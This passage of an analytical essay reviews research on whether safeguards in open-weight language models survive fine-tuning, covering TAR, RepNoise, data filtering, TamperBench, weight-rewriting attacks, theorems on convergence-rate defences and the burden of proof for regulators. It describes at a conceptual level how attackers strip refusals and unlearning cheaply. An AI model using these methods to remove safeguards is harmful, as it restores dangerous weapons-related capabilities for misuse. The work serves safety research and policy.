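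If the regulator does give credit for the safeguard, it must set a standard for durability, and "ought implies can" applies again to the developer's duty if no developer can meet that standard. The regulator would also need to know whether removing the safeguard really costs $20,000 or whether the developer missed a cheaper attack.

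## How well safeguards on open weights hold up in tests

Developers' own tests have been a poor guide to how hard their safeguards are to remove. Several teams have reported safeguards that withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers can usually defeat such safeguards in a few hundred. Data filtering has held up best, but researchers have still restored filtered abilities with less than $100 of computing.

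### TAR and its retests

Many of these tests measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons work, but not the dangerous details. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A safeguard holds on this measure if the score stays near 25% after an attack.

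Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR in 2024 against up to 26 simulated attackers, many of which were not used in its training. They added some of these after those attackers broke earlier versions of the method. TAR resisted attacks far better than the 12 other safeguards in the comparison. Qi and colleagues quote a stronger version of the team's claim, covering 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 attackers.

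Qi and colleagues used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on the TAR-protected 8-billion-parameter model that Tamirisa and colleagues had published. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices in training. The reported scores fell within the range they saw, so the original numbers were genuine. But each attack's highest score was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

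An attacker can keep the best run and throw the others away. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has an independent 30% chance of success on each try, a single test will probably make the safeguard look sound, but an attacker who tries five times succeeds 83% of the time. A developer that runs each attack once is therefore testing the safeguard only against attackers who try once.

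A retest of RepNoise, another safeguard, also found it less robust than first reported. Its developers had reported that a 7-billion-parameter model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In some of the retest's settings, the worst of five repeat runs left the model about as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard.

TAR also reduced the model's usefulness more than the original tests showed. Qi and colleagues found that its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and its score on programming tasks from 55% to 21%. It often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. This was the second version of the model, which the TAR team released to correct a flaw in its training data. The first version was more fluent about biology, but it also kept more of the forbidden knowledge than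 the standard test showed. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions in a chat format.

TAR therefore fell short of durability even before an attack. Qi and colleagues examined only two methods, and they accept that such safeguards may still make attacks harder in some cases. However, later tests of similar methods have gone no better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, withstand at most several hundred training steps when another team tests them.

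### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance*, the data-filtering experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the rest on filtered data. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text closely related to the forbidden subject. They ran four attacks of about 10,000 steps each.

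For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Filtering held up more than ten times as long.

O'Brien and colleagues took unusual care to keep models from scoring well without knowing any biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side.

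Filtering also held up against harmless fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no forbidden knowledge. Developers could therefore already meet a rule requiring only that safeguards survive ordinary customisation, at least for subjects that a filter can identify.

None of the team's defences, alone or together, held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with relevant text. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data, but this failed and often raised the filtered models' scores. The models were weak by design, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology questions. The experiment is good evidence that filtering works better than suppression after training, but it is less informative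 about a model that could give real help with a pathogen.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a later and much larger test of trained refusal. It covered 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering, two of which were harmless fine-tuning. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging. An automatic grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. The researchers excluded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

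Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences added. TAR was the most effective of these defences, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

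Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None resisted every attack while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the team tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, that attack's harmfulness score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences tuned this way still allowed scores of at least 0.82. A claim that Booster works is therefore accurate only if it specifies the attacker.

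Size gave no protection in early tests, where harmfulness reached 0.86 to 0.93 in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about the same as in small models. TamperBench did not test data filtering, so its results apply to refusals and similar defences. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues similarly wrote that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the wider range of tampering.

### Filtering as models grow

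The models that regulators worry about are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. In 2026, three teams tested this by training families of models at increasing sizes.

Rathi and Radford published first, in January, using medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject and models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. These figures measure the model's ability at release, however, and it may still learn medicine quickly with further training.

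For tampering, the gains were much smaller. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model perform as well as an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 13 times as much text to overcome token filtering as to overcome RMU, a leading unlearning method. Document filtering raised the amount only to 1.5 times that for RMU, far less than its tenfold advantage over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, filters and thresholds for recovery, so neither refutes the other, but the advantage of document filtering evidently depends a good deal on the setting.

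*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Researchers use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

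The filter had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions about viral mutations improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale, while the filtered model's improved by 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved equally. Most of the filter's effect came from one family of viruses, and for some others it made almost no difference.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and measured how much computing the models needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. They measured this in exaFLOPs, each of which is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

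| Parameters | Computing to catch up on viral proteins |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

From 150 million to 650 million parameters, a roughly fourfold increase, the cost of recovery rose at least ninefold. From 650 million to 3 billion, a nearly fivefold increase, it rose three- to sixfold. Recovery therefore gets more expensive as models grow, but in the second step its cost may have risen no faster than model size. At 3 billion parameters it cost $47 to $79, and the team concluded that filtering is not durable against an attacker with modest computing power and the right data. They also estimated that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack cost about $50. By that estimate, the $200 in the invented case overstates the safeguard's protection.

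The most encouraging result came in November, from Glarou and Jaggi's DETER. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They compared this with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU applied to a filtered model. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

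| Parameters | Filtering plus RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

Filtering did little harm to general ability. At the largest size, the filtered model's error on ordinary text was almost the same as an unfiltered model's, although the filtered model lost some ability in biology.

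The 20-fold figure warrants caution, partly because it is a multiple of a very small number, since filtering alone resisted the attack for only 100,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi also changed two settings at the largest size, using gentler suppression and more aggressive token filtering, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. And the advantage depends on how recovery is measured. They stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. When they measured performance on medical exam questions instead, DETER remained more resistant than document filtering, but by the end of the attack token filtering was equally resistant.

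### The dispute over Deep Ignorance

In October, Rosati and colleagues challenged the best-known result in the field. They argued that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resist fine-tuning because of how their weights happen to represent the function the models compute, not because the models lack knowledge.

The argument rests on the fact that different weights can describe exactly the same model. Take a toy model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by both:

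f(x) = a · b · x

A model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, computes 4x whether a = 2 and b = 2 or a = 4 and b = 1. The two versions give identical outputs, but they learn at different speeds. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². That sum is 8 for the first version and 17 for the second, so the second learns about twice as fast. A large language model can likewise have many equivalent forms, some of which learn faster than others.

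Rosati and colleagues took two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one unfiltered. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's answers. Then they fine-tuned both originals and both rewritten versions for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 held-out questions.

| Model | As published | Rewritten |
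|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% | 42.7% (slower form) |
| Filtered | 45.3% | 54.0% (faster form) |

The published unfiltered model scored nearly 15 points higher than the published filtered model. Fine-tuning the filtered model cut that lead to 6 points and eliminated it on the questions used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned unfiltered model scored slightly lower than the published filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the biology that the filter removed.

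Rosati and colleagues suggest from their experiment that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is accounted for. Elsewhere they limit this conclusion to the runs and budget they tested, and the experiment supports that narrower claim much better. They also present a proof that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow recovery, which they describe as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

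The attack ran for only 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000. It also trained the models on questions from the test itself instead of on scientific papers, and a model can improve at such questions partly by getting used to their style. Rosati and colleagues ran each version three times and held back only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The remaining 6-point lead could be due to chance, or the true lead could be twice as large.

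A more serious gap is that they compared the filtered model, rewritten to learn faster, with the unfiltered model as published, which might also have learned faster if rewritten. By their own reasoning, a fair comparison uses each model's fastest form. Repeating the full-length attack with both models in their fastest known forms would largely settle the matter.

Short tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Rewriting a model into another form takes one pass over some of its weights and needs no data, so an attacker can do it with very little compute. A developer that attacks only the published form may therefore overestimate how hard the safeguards are to remove. A developer could also make an unprotected model look resistant by publishing it in a form that is slow to fine-tune.

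### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues measured how far each model gets in a fixed, short attack. It is quite possible that a full attack costs less than a restaurant meal for two and that filtering still slows attackers down, with better filtering slowing them more and the form of the weights also affecting their speed.

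Other differences are harder to reconcile. In DETER, a filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up after 100,000 tokens of medical text, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still resisting after 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. The *Deep Ignorance* models were nearly seven times larger, but size alone cannot explain the gap, because in DETER larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up after filtering alone. The choice of subject probably explains part of it. A model trained on a lot of biology already knows much of what it needs to learn medicine, whereas the remaining data may contain less that is closely related to weapons. The measure of recovery probably matters too, since predicting the wording of medical articles is a different skill from answering expert questions. The two results can't be compared directly until someone runs the same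 test on both sets of models.

The teams also disagree about model size, but by less than their results suggest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. But Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If every model needed the same amount of fine-tuning, the share would fall with size in the first experiment and stay level in the second. The remaining disagreement may reflect a difference between proteins and text.

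Rosati and colleagues' objection applies less to the two medical studies than to *Deep Ignorance*. Both medical studies tuned the attacker's learning rate separately for each model, so learning slowly at one rate would have done less to make a model look resistant. The problem remains, because rewriting a model can speed up learning in some weights and slow it in others in ways that a single learning rate cannot correct for.

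None of these experiments comes near the $10,000 standard in the invented case. For a rule that strict, the evidence so far supports the claim that nobody knows how to build a durable safeguard. The claim is false for weaker standards, because filtering withstands harmless fine-tuning and several methods withstand an attacker who makes one quick attempt.

### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because someone else already has. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times story from May 2026, describes how reporters used a free tool to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and had downloaded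 those models 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of that model's release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

Both totals come from the creator, who has an incentive to report large numbers, and one person or program can download a model many times. Taken at face value, they work out to about 3,700 downloads per altered model. If each alteration had cost $200, that would come to about five cents per download, too little to deter anyone.

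Counts of altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, support the same conclusion. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report also from May 2026, counts over 6,000 models that people had altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 in July, but it includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored", so the difference may not reflect growth. Hugging Face removed one model whose makers advertised it for cyberattacks, but many others remain.

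These numbers show how easily refusals can be removed, but not how much harm follows. According to WXXI News, the evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Security researchers and police have legitimate uses for models without refusals. The figures also provide little information about data filtering, because they count models that have lost their refusals.

### Claims and retests side by side

The table compares what each method's developers reported with what other teams found. Units differ between rows, so results are safer to compare within a row than across rows.

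| Method | Model size (parameters) | Resistance shown by its authors | Resistance found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | 0.6 to 70 billion | No general claim of tamper resistance | Hossain and colleagues: at least one highly effective attack on every model |
| RepNoise | 7 billion | Over 90% refusals after up to 10,000 harmful examples | Qi and colleagues: in some settings, no better than no safeguard in the worst of five runs |
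| TAR | 8 billion | Hundreds of steps, or 5,000 in one version of the claim | Qi and colleagues: over 60% on biology questions in the best of five runs; Hossain and colleagues: worst harmfulness 0.76 instead of 0.88, with a large loss of usefulness |
| Document filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion | About 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Rosati and colleagues: lead over the unfiltered model cut from 15 to 6 points in a 293-step test |
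| Token filtering | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 13 times as much text as RMU at the largest size | Glarou and Jaggi: 2.2 times as much text as document filtering at 1.03 billion |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing at the largest size | No retest among these studies |
| DETER | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 20 times as much text as document filtering at the largest size | No retest among these studies |

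## What would show that durable safeguards are infeasible

Attackers can remove every published safeguard for far less than $10,000. That is not enough to establish the excuse view, which is that developers *cannot* meet such a standard. People use "infeasible" for both claims and for several others, and each needs different evidence.

### Five claims that share a word

The standard in the invented case is that the model must stay useful and that, for three years, removing its safeguards must cost a skilled developer at least $10,000. Someone who calls this infeasible might mean any of five things.

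| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is there such evidence for the $10,000 standard? |
|---|---|---|
| It is logically impossible | An argument from the definitions alone | No |
| A theorem rules it out | A proof, and reason to think real models and attackers fit its assumptions | No |
| Nobody knows how to do it at present | Independent attacks on the best known methods | Yes, for published methods |
| It costs too much | A working method and its price | No, because there is no method to price |
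| This developer has not done it | Tests of this developer's model | Yes |

A badly written rule can easily be proved logically impossible to meet. If a rule demands a safeguard that no attacker can remove on any budget, no safeguard can meet it, because anyone who holds the weights can overwrite them with those of an unprotected model. The contradiction disappears once the rule states a budget, because overwriting is useful only to someone who already has an equally good unprotected model or can afford to train one.

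The claim that nobody knows how to build durable safeguards can be true only as of a particular date. In 1976, for example, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the first way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists greater tamper resistance among its research goals, which would be odd if the problem were thought insoluble. A developer that relies on the claim for one model has to check it again for the next.

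A developer cannot consistently claim both that nobody knows how to build the safeguard and that building it would cost too much, because only a known method can be priced. Data filtering is inexpensive, but it doesn't meet the $10,000 standard.

The last claim in the table is the weakest. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, notes many well-known cases in which people know how to do something but lack the ability. A small company might know from published papers exactly how to filter a training set, but lack the computers to train a model on it. Its failure would be due to its budget, so it would not show whether other developers could succeed.

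If a theorem rules out a safeguard, then nobody knows how to build it and this developer has not built it. But a safeguard isn't shown to be impossible by the fact that this developer has not built it, or even that nobody knows how, though people are often tempted to conclude that it is.

### The safe and the chess champion

A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, is one of 2^(112 billion) possible files of that size, a number with about 34 billion digits. Perhaps one of those files is a useful model with a durable safeguard, but nobody knows which. That leaves open whether the developer can fit such a safeguard.

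Philosophers have argued over a similar case. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) claims that she cannot beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although she can make every move in some series that would beat him. For her, being able to do something means that trying would significantly raise the chance of doing it. By this standard, the tennis player Pete Sampras can serve an ace against most opponents, even though he will sometimes fail. But however hard Howard-Snyder tried to beat Karpov, her chances would barely change.

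Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999) with the example of a locked safe. You can dial any ten digits, including the ten that open it, but you don't know which they are. At ten seconds a try, dialling every combination would take more than 3,000 years. Carlson points out that opening the safe and dialling the right number may be one action under two descriptions. If you tried to dial that particular number, you would succeed, so in one sense you can open the safe.

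In that sense, the developer can fit a durable safeguard if one exists, and the excuse view fails. But this sense of "can" is too generous. Andrić (2016), who examines the exchange, borrows Eric Wiland's example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. Nobody can write it, even though anyone who can type could press the right keys. A theory that counts this as an ability is too permissive. Similarly, developers cannot fit a safeguard that nobody knows how to find, so the excuse view is right on this point.

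Andrić adds that a moral theory could require Howard-Snyder to make the winning moves, since she can make them, without requiring her to beat Karpov. This approach would not work as a rule for developers, because the regulator would have to order the developer to publish one particular 14-gigabyte file without being able to say which one.

Vranas requires less for ability than Howard-Snyder does. He requires know-how, but a player who usually loses to an opponent may still be able to beat him, perhaps without realising it. On this view, a developer that applies a known method to a much larger model might already meet the $10,000 standard without knowing it. The developer's sincere belief that it can't meet the standard is therefore weak evidence until somebody attacks the model.

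Searching for a durable safeguard differs from guessing a safe's combination in two ways. A safe certainly has a combination, but nobody knows whether any of the possible files is a useful model with a durable safeguard. Training also gives researchers some feedback along the way, because they can measure whether each change made the safeguard stronger, while someone guessing a combination learns only whether the whole guess is right.

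The second difference affects what developers can truthfully say. Trying to add a durable safeguard to a model due out next month would hardly raise the chance of success, but paying several teams to look for one over five years might raise it a good deal. By Howard-Snyder's test, a developer may be unable to add the safeguard now but able to help find it. She also holds that ignorance does not excuse people when it results from their own failings, so a developer that could easily have learned of a published method cannot use ignorance of it as an excuse.

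### Slowing the attacker down

Two theoretical results from 2026 come closest to proving that durable safeguards are infeasible. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study safeguards that slow further training.

Fine-tuning works by moving downhill on a surface that represents the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a long step overshoots, so the attacker has to take many short ones. For the best training method that uses only the slope, on a simple bowl-shaped surface, the number of steps that guarantees success is about

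d × √(2L / ε)

where d is the distance to weights that do what the attacker wants, L is the curvature and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A developer can raise L before release without noticeably changing the model's answers. Raising it 10,000-fold multiplies the number of steps by 100.

In Rosati and colleagues' analysis, the only way to raise the curvature without limit is to inflate the amount by which some of the model's weight matrices (its tables of weights) stretch the signals that pass through them. They prove this for networks whose inputs stay within fixed limits and whose other parts do not amplify signals much. They then prove that an attacker can undo the change by making the model bigger. If the largest stretch is M, a model up to k times the size brings it down to

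M^(1/k)

If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the stretch to 1,000, tripling the size reduces it to 100, and making the model six times larger reduces it to 10. The developer has to square M to double the size the attacker needs. In a test on a small 360-million-parameter model, the strongest setting forced the attacker to enlarge the protected model about tenfold, but the time for each training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

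This seriously weakens the case for one family of safeguards, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training cannot by itself protect against a capable attacker. For several reasons, however, it does not prove that durable safeguards are impossible.

The theorem concerns L, but the number of steps also depends on d, the distance between a model's starting weights and the weights fine-tuning needs to reach. Rosati and colleagues set d aside because it is usually small for a trained model and because earlier attempts to increase it failed. Both reasons are based on the models people have studied. A model that has never seen a subject might start further away, and only experiments can show whether it does.

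A larger model could also make the attack more expensive. If a tenfold larger model cost ten times as much to train, a $200 removal cost would become $2,000. If the cost rose only as much as the time per step did in the small test, it would become about $560. Both fall short of $10,000, but the theorem doesn't determine the original removal cost. A safeguard that already cost $4,000 to remove might reach $10,000 if this one were added.

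The theorem does not cover some approaches. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at encryption and at hardware that checks what it is running. Tse and colleagues describe proposals of this kind, in which a model would run or accept changes only after an authorised decryption step, and say that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models. But if someone else must authorise each change, the model is no longer one that anyone can download, run and modify. Tse and colleagues also mention work that trains a model to keep chosen abilities in separate parts, which the developer can leave out of the release. So far this has worked only at small scale.

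Rosati and colleagues' own safeguard barely affects the model's test scores, but it blocks all further training, harmless or not. A clinic, for example, could use the model but could not train it on its own notes. This drawback matters for any standard that requires the model to stay useful.

### Removing the information

In the October paper on *Deep Ignorance*, Rosati and colleagues prove that even if a model contains no information about a dangerous subject, that alone does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach it that subject. Their proof uses an example small enough to check by hand.

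Suppose every question x is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The model answers a · x, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It answers 0 to everything, so its answers reveal nothing about the right ones. Its error is

½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. Any guarantee that holds for every model with no information must hold for this one, so it cannot guarantee that training will take more than one step.

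Another of their examples shows how little the theorem rules out, since two models can contain identical information even though one is as easy to retrain as possible and the other as hard as possible. Suppose a model with parameters a and b outputs a · b · x for an input x. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the correct answers, but the model learns them in one training step. If a and b are both 0, the output is still always zero, but the slope is zero with respect to both parameters, so gradient-based training never changes the model.

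The theorem therefore refutes the argument that a model must be durable because all the dangerous data is gone, but it does not rule out filtering the data and then showing by testing that the model is slow to relearn. Rosati and colleagues say that a guarantee would need further assumptions about how the model learns under attack. Nobody has found assumptions that are both realistic and strong enough, but the theorem does not show that none exist.

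### What twenty failures would show

Without a theorem proving it, the case for infeasibility depends on the record of failed attempts. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues tested whether ten earlier safeguards could withstand fine-tuning on biology questions. All ten failed once the attacker tried several learning rates, and at the fastest rate each failed in fewer than 130 steps on average.

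Suppose, to take a round number, that researchers have made 20 attempts at the $10,000 standard and all have failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for such cases in the 18th century. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 attempts with no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%, that the next attempt will succeed. The rule assumes that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first attempt.

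A 4.5% chance is low for one attempt, but there will be others. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (n + m + 1)

For another 20 attempts, this probability is 20/41, or about 49%. Twenty straight failures would therefore leave roughly even odds that someone succeeds within the next twenty attempts, so they would fall far short of showing that nobody can.

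The answer changes if durable safeguards might be impossible. Laplace's starting assumption assigns this zero probability. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* proposes a starting assumption that assigns some probability to success rates of exactly 0 and 1. The table uses a simplified version, which adds some initial probability of impossibility to Laplace's assumption.

| Initial chance that it is impossible | After 20 failures | Next attempt succeeds | At least one of the next 20 succeeds |
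|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 50% | 95% | 0.2% | 2% |

The 20 failures make everyone more pessimistic, but how pessimistic depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Someone who started out thinking that impossibility was as likely as not would now be nearly certain of it, while someone who never considered it would expect success before long.

Laplace's starting point is questionable here anyway. As *Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes, it gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, which is far too high for a hard engineering problem. According to Epoch AI's *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule*, the rule does especially badly when success is expected to take a long time and the observation period has been short. That describes tamper resistance, where most of the methods are only a few years old. Anyone who expected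 the problem to take decades should not change their estimate much because of failures in the first few years. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend putting all available information into the starting assumption when an event is possible but has never happened, even where a vaguer assumption would look more cautious.

A deeper problem is that the rule treats attempts as independent, and attempts to build a safeguard are not. Of the ten safeguards that Rosati and colleagues tested, nine protected the same 8-billion-parameter model, and several are variations on one idea. If 20 attempts amount to four ideas, each tried five times, the rule gives the next new idea a 1/6 chance of success instead of 1/22.

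Researchers also learn from failed safeguards, so later attempts should be better. But attackers learn too, and a technique that breaks one safeguard often breaks the next. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Counting only successes and failures also discards useful information. A safeguard that costs $50 to remove and one that costs $9,000 both fail the standard, but if the cost of removal rose from $50 to $9,000 over a series of failures, that would be a good reason to expect success soon. Nearly all published attempts also involve models far smaller than the ones regulators worry about. Their failure suggests that the next small experiment will probably fail too, but it is much weaker evidence about what a large company could do if it made the problem a priority.

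### Why the excuse view needs more evidence

Write cost(a, m) for what attack a costs against safeguard m. To show that the $10,000 standard is infeasible, the excuse view has to establish that

for every m within reach, there is an a with cost(a, m) < $10,000

A durable safeguard is "within reach" if a developer could find and fit it with reasonable effort. The claim that none is within reach doesn't rule out a safeguard that would take a thousand years of research to find, since that would be no use to anyone now. But the claim does cover methods that nobody has tried, so a successful attack on TAR, which shows only that TAR fails, is not enough to establish it.

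The no-release view makes a claim about one model. If m₀ is the safeguard on that model, it is enough that nobody has shown that

for every a, cost(a, m₀) ≥ $10,000

A single cheap attack can prove that a particular safeguard is not durable. A researcher with $200 and a free weekend could therefore produce the evidence that the no-release view requires about that safeguard. The excuse view requires evidence that durable safeguards are infeasible in general, which would take a theorem or a very long record of well-funded failures.

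The earlier argument for the no-release view started from the premise that nobody can build a durable safeguard, but a weaker premise is enough, namely that the developer's current model lacks one. The conditional duty forbids releasing a model without such a safeguard, so a developer that could build one next year has to wait until then.

Showing that a safeguard *is* durable is also difficult, because that claim covers every attack. Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of change that a tester should consider, including fine-tuning, deleting weights and merging the model with another. They also cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke a leading method for removing knowledge. A model may well have a durable safeguard that nobody has verified, and who carries the burden of proof then determines what should happen.

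A proof that no developer could ever meet the standard would supply the premise the excuse view lacks. But it would also support the no-release view's case for withholding dangerous models permanently, since there would be no point in waiting for a better safeguard.

| View | What it has to show | Does the evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Nobody could meet the standard with reasonable effort, and releasing without the safeguard is permissible | No. There is good evidence that nobody knows how to meet a strict standard, but none that nobody could |
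| No-release | The model is dangerous enough to need a durable safeguard, and nobody has shown that it has one | The second part, yes, for strict standards. The first part needs tests of each model |
| Best-effort | Which safeguards are practicable, how much each one adds to the removal cost, and that publishing is better than withholding | In part. Researchers have compared methods on small models, but rarely on large ones |
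| Remaining-risk | What an attacker could get from the model, and how much danger is tolerable | In part. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab ran such tests, but there is no agreed limit |

The best-effort and remaining-risk views don't depend on a claim about what is impossible, so developers can gather the relevant evidence before a release.

### Impossible against whom?

Whether a standard is feasible also depends on the attacker. Rosati and colleagues say that even a defence that forces attackers to spend heavily on training would deter only those with little skill or money, and would not stop a state developing weapons. The same is almost certainly true of any safeguard, because a state with enough computing power can train a comparable model of its own. Developers could not comply with a rule that required them to stop such a state.

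Even if no safeguard can withstand a state, it may still be possible to meet a rule that only requires safeguards to withstand amateurs. A safeguard that holds against a strong attacker also holds against a weaker one with the same tools. If a hobbyist can remove a safeguard in an afternoon, a state can as well, but a state's success is very weak evidence that a hobbyist could do the same.

However, amateurs can download altered copies of a model, so a rule meant to stop amateurs has to require safeguards that withstand whoever posts those copies. States are less of a concern here, because a government that removes a model's safeguards for a secret weapons programme has good reason not to post the result. The main concern is therefore skilled enthusiasts, and a developer who says that such a rule is impossible to meet needs evidence about attackers with an enthusiast's skill and budget.

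## Who must prove what

When a developer wants to publish a model, someone has to decide whether to release it, even if nobody can tell whether its safeguard would hold or how much danger the model would add. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be with open weights.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two different duties. The party with the burden of production must present evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. The two burdens can fall on different parties. For example, a law could make a developer hand over its test results but still require the government to convince a court that the results show a danger.

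### Four questions

People who say that developers should have to prove their models safe usually run several questions together.

| Question | Who can best supply the evidence | Who might lose if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the model without its safeguards? | The developer on what the model can do, the government on who would misuse it | The developer of a very capable model; otherwise whoever wants a restriction |
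| Does the safeguard hold? | The developer, then anyone with an attack to try | The developer |
| Is a better safeguard infeasible? | The developer on its own efforts, outside researchers on the field | Whoever relies on the answer |
| Is release worth the risk? | Users on the benefits, health and security experts on the harm | The side whose mistake would cost more |

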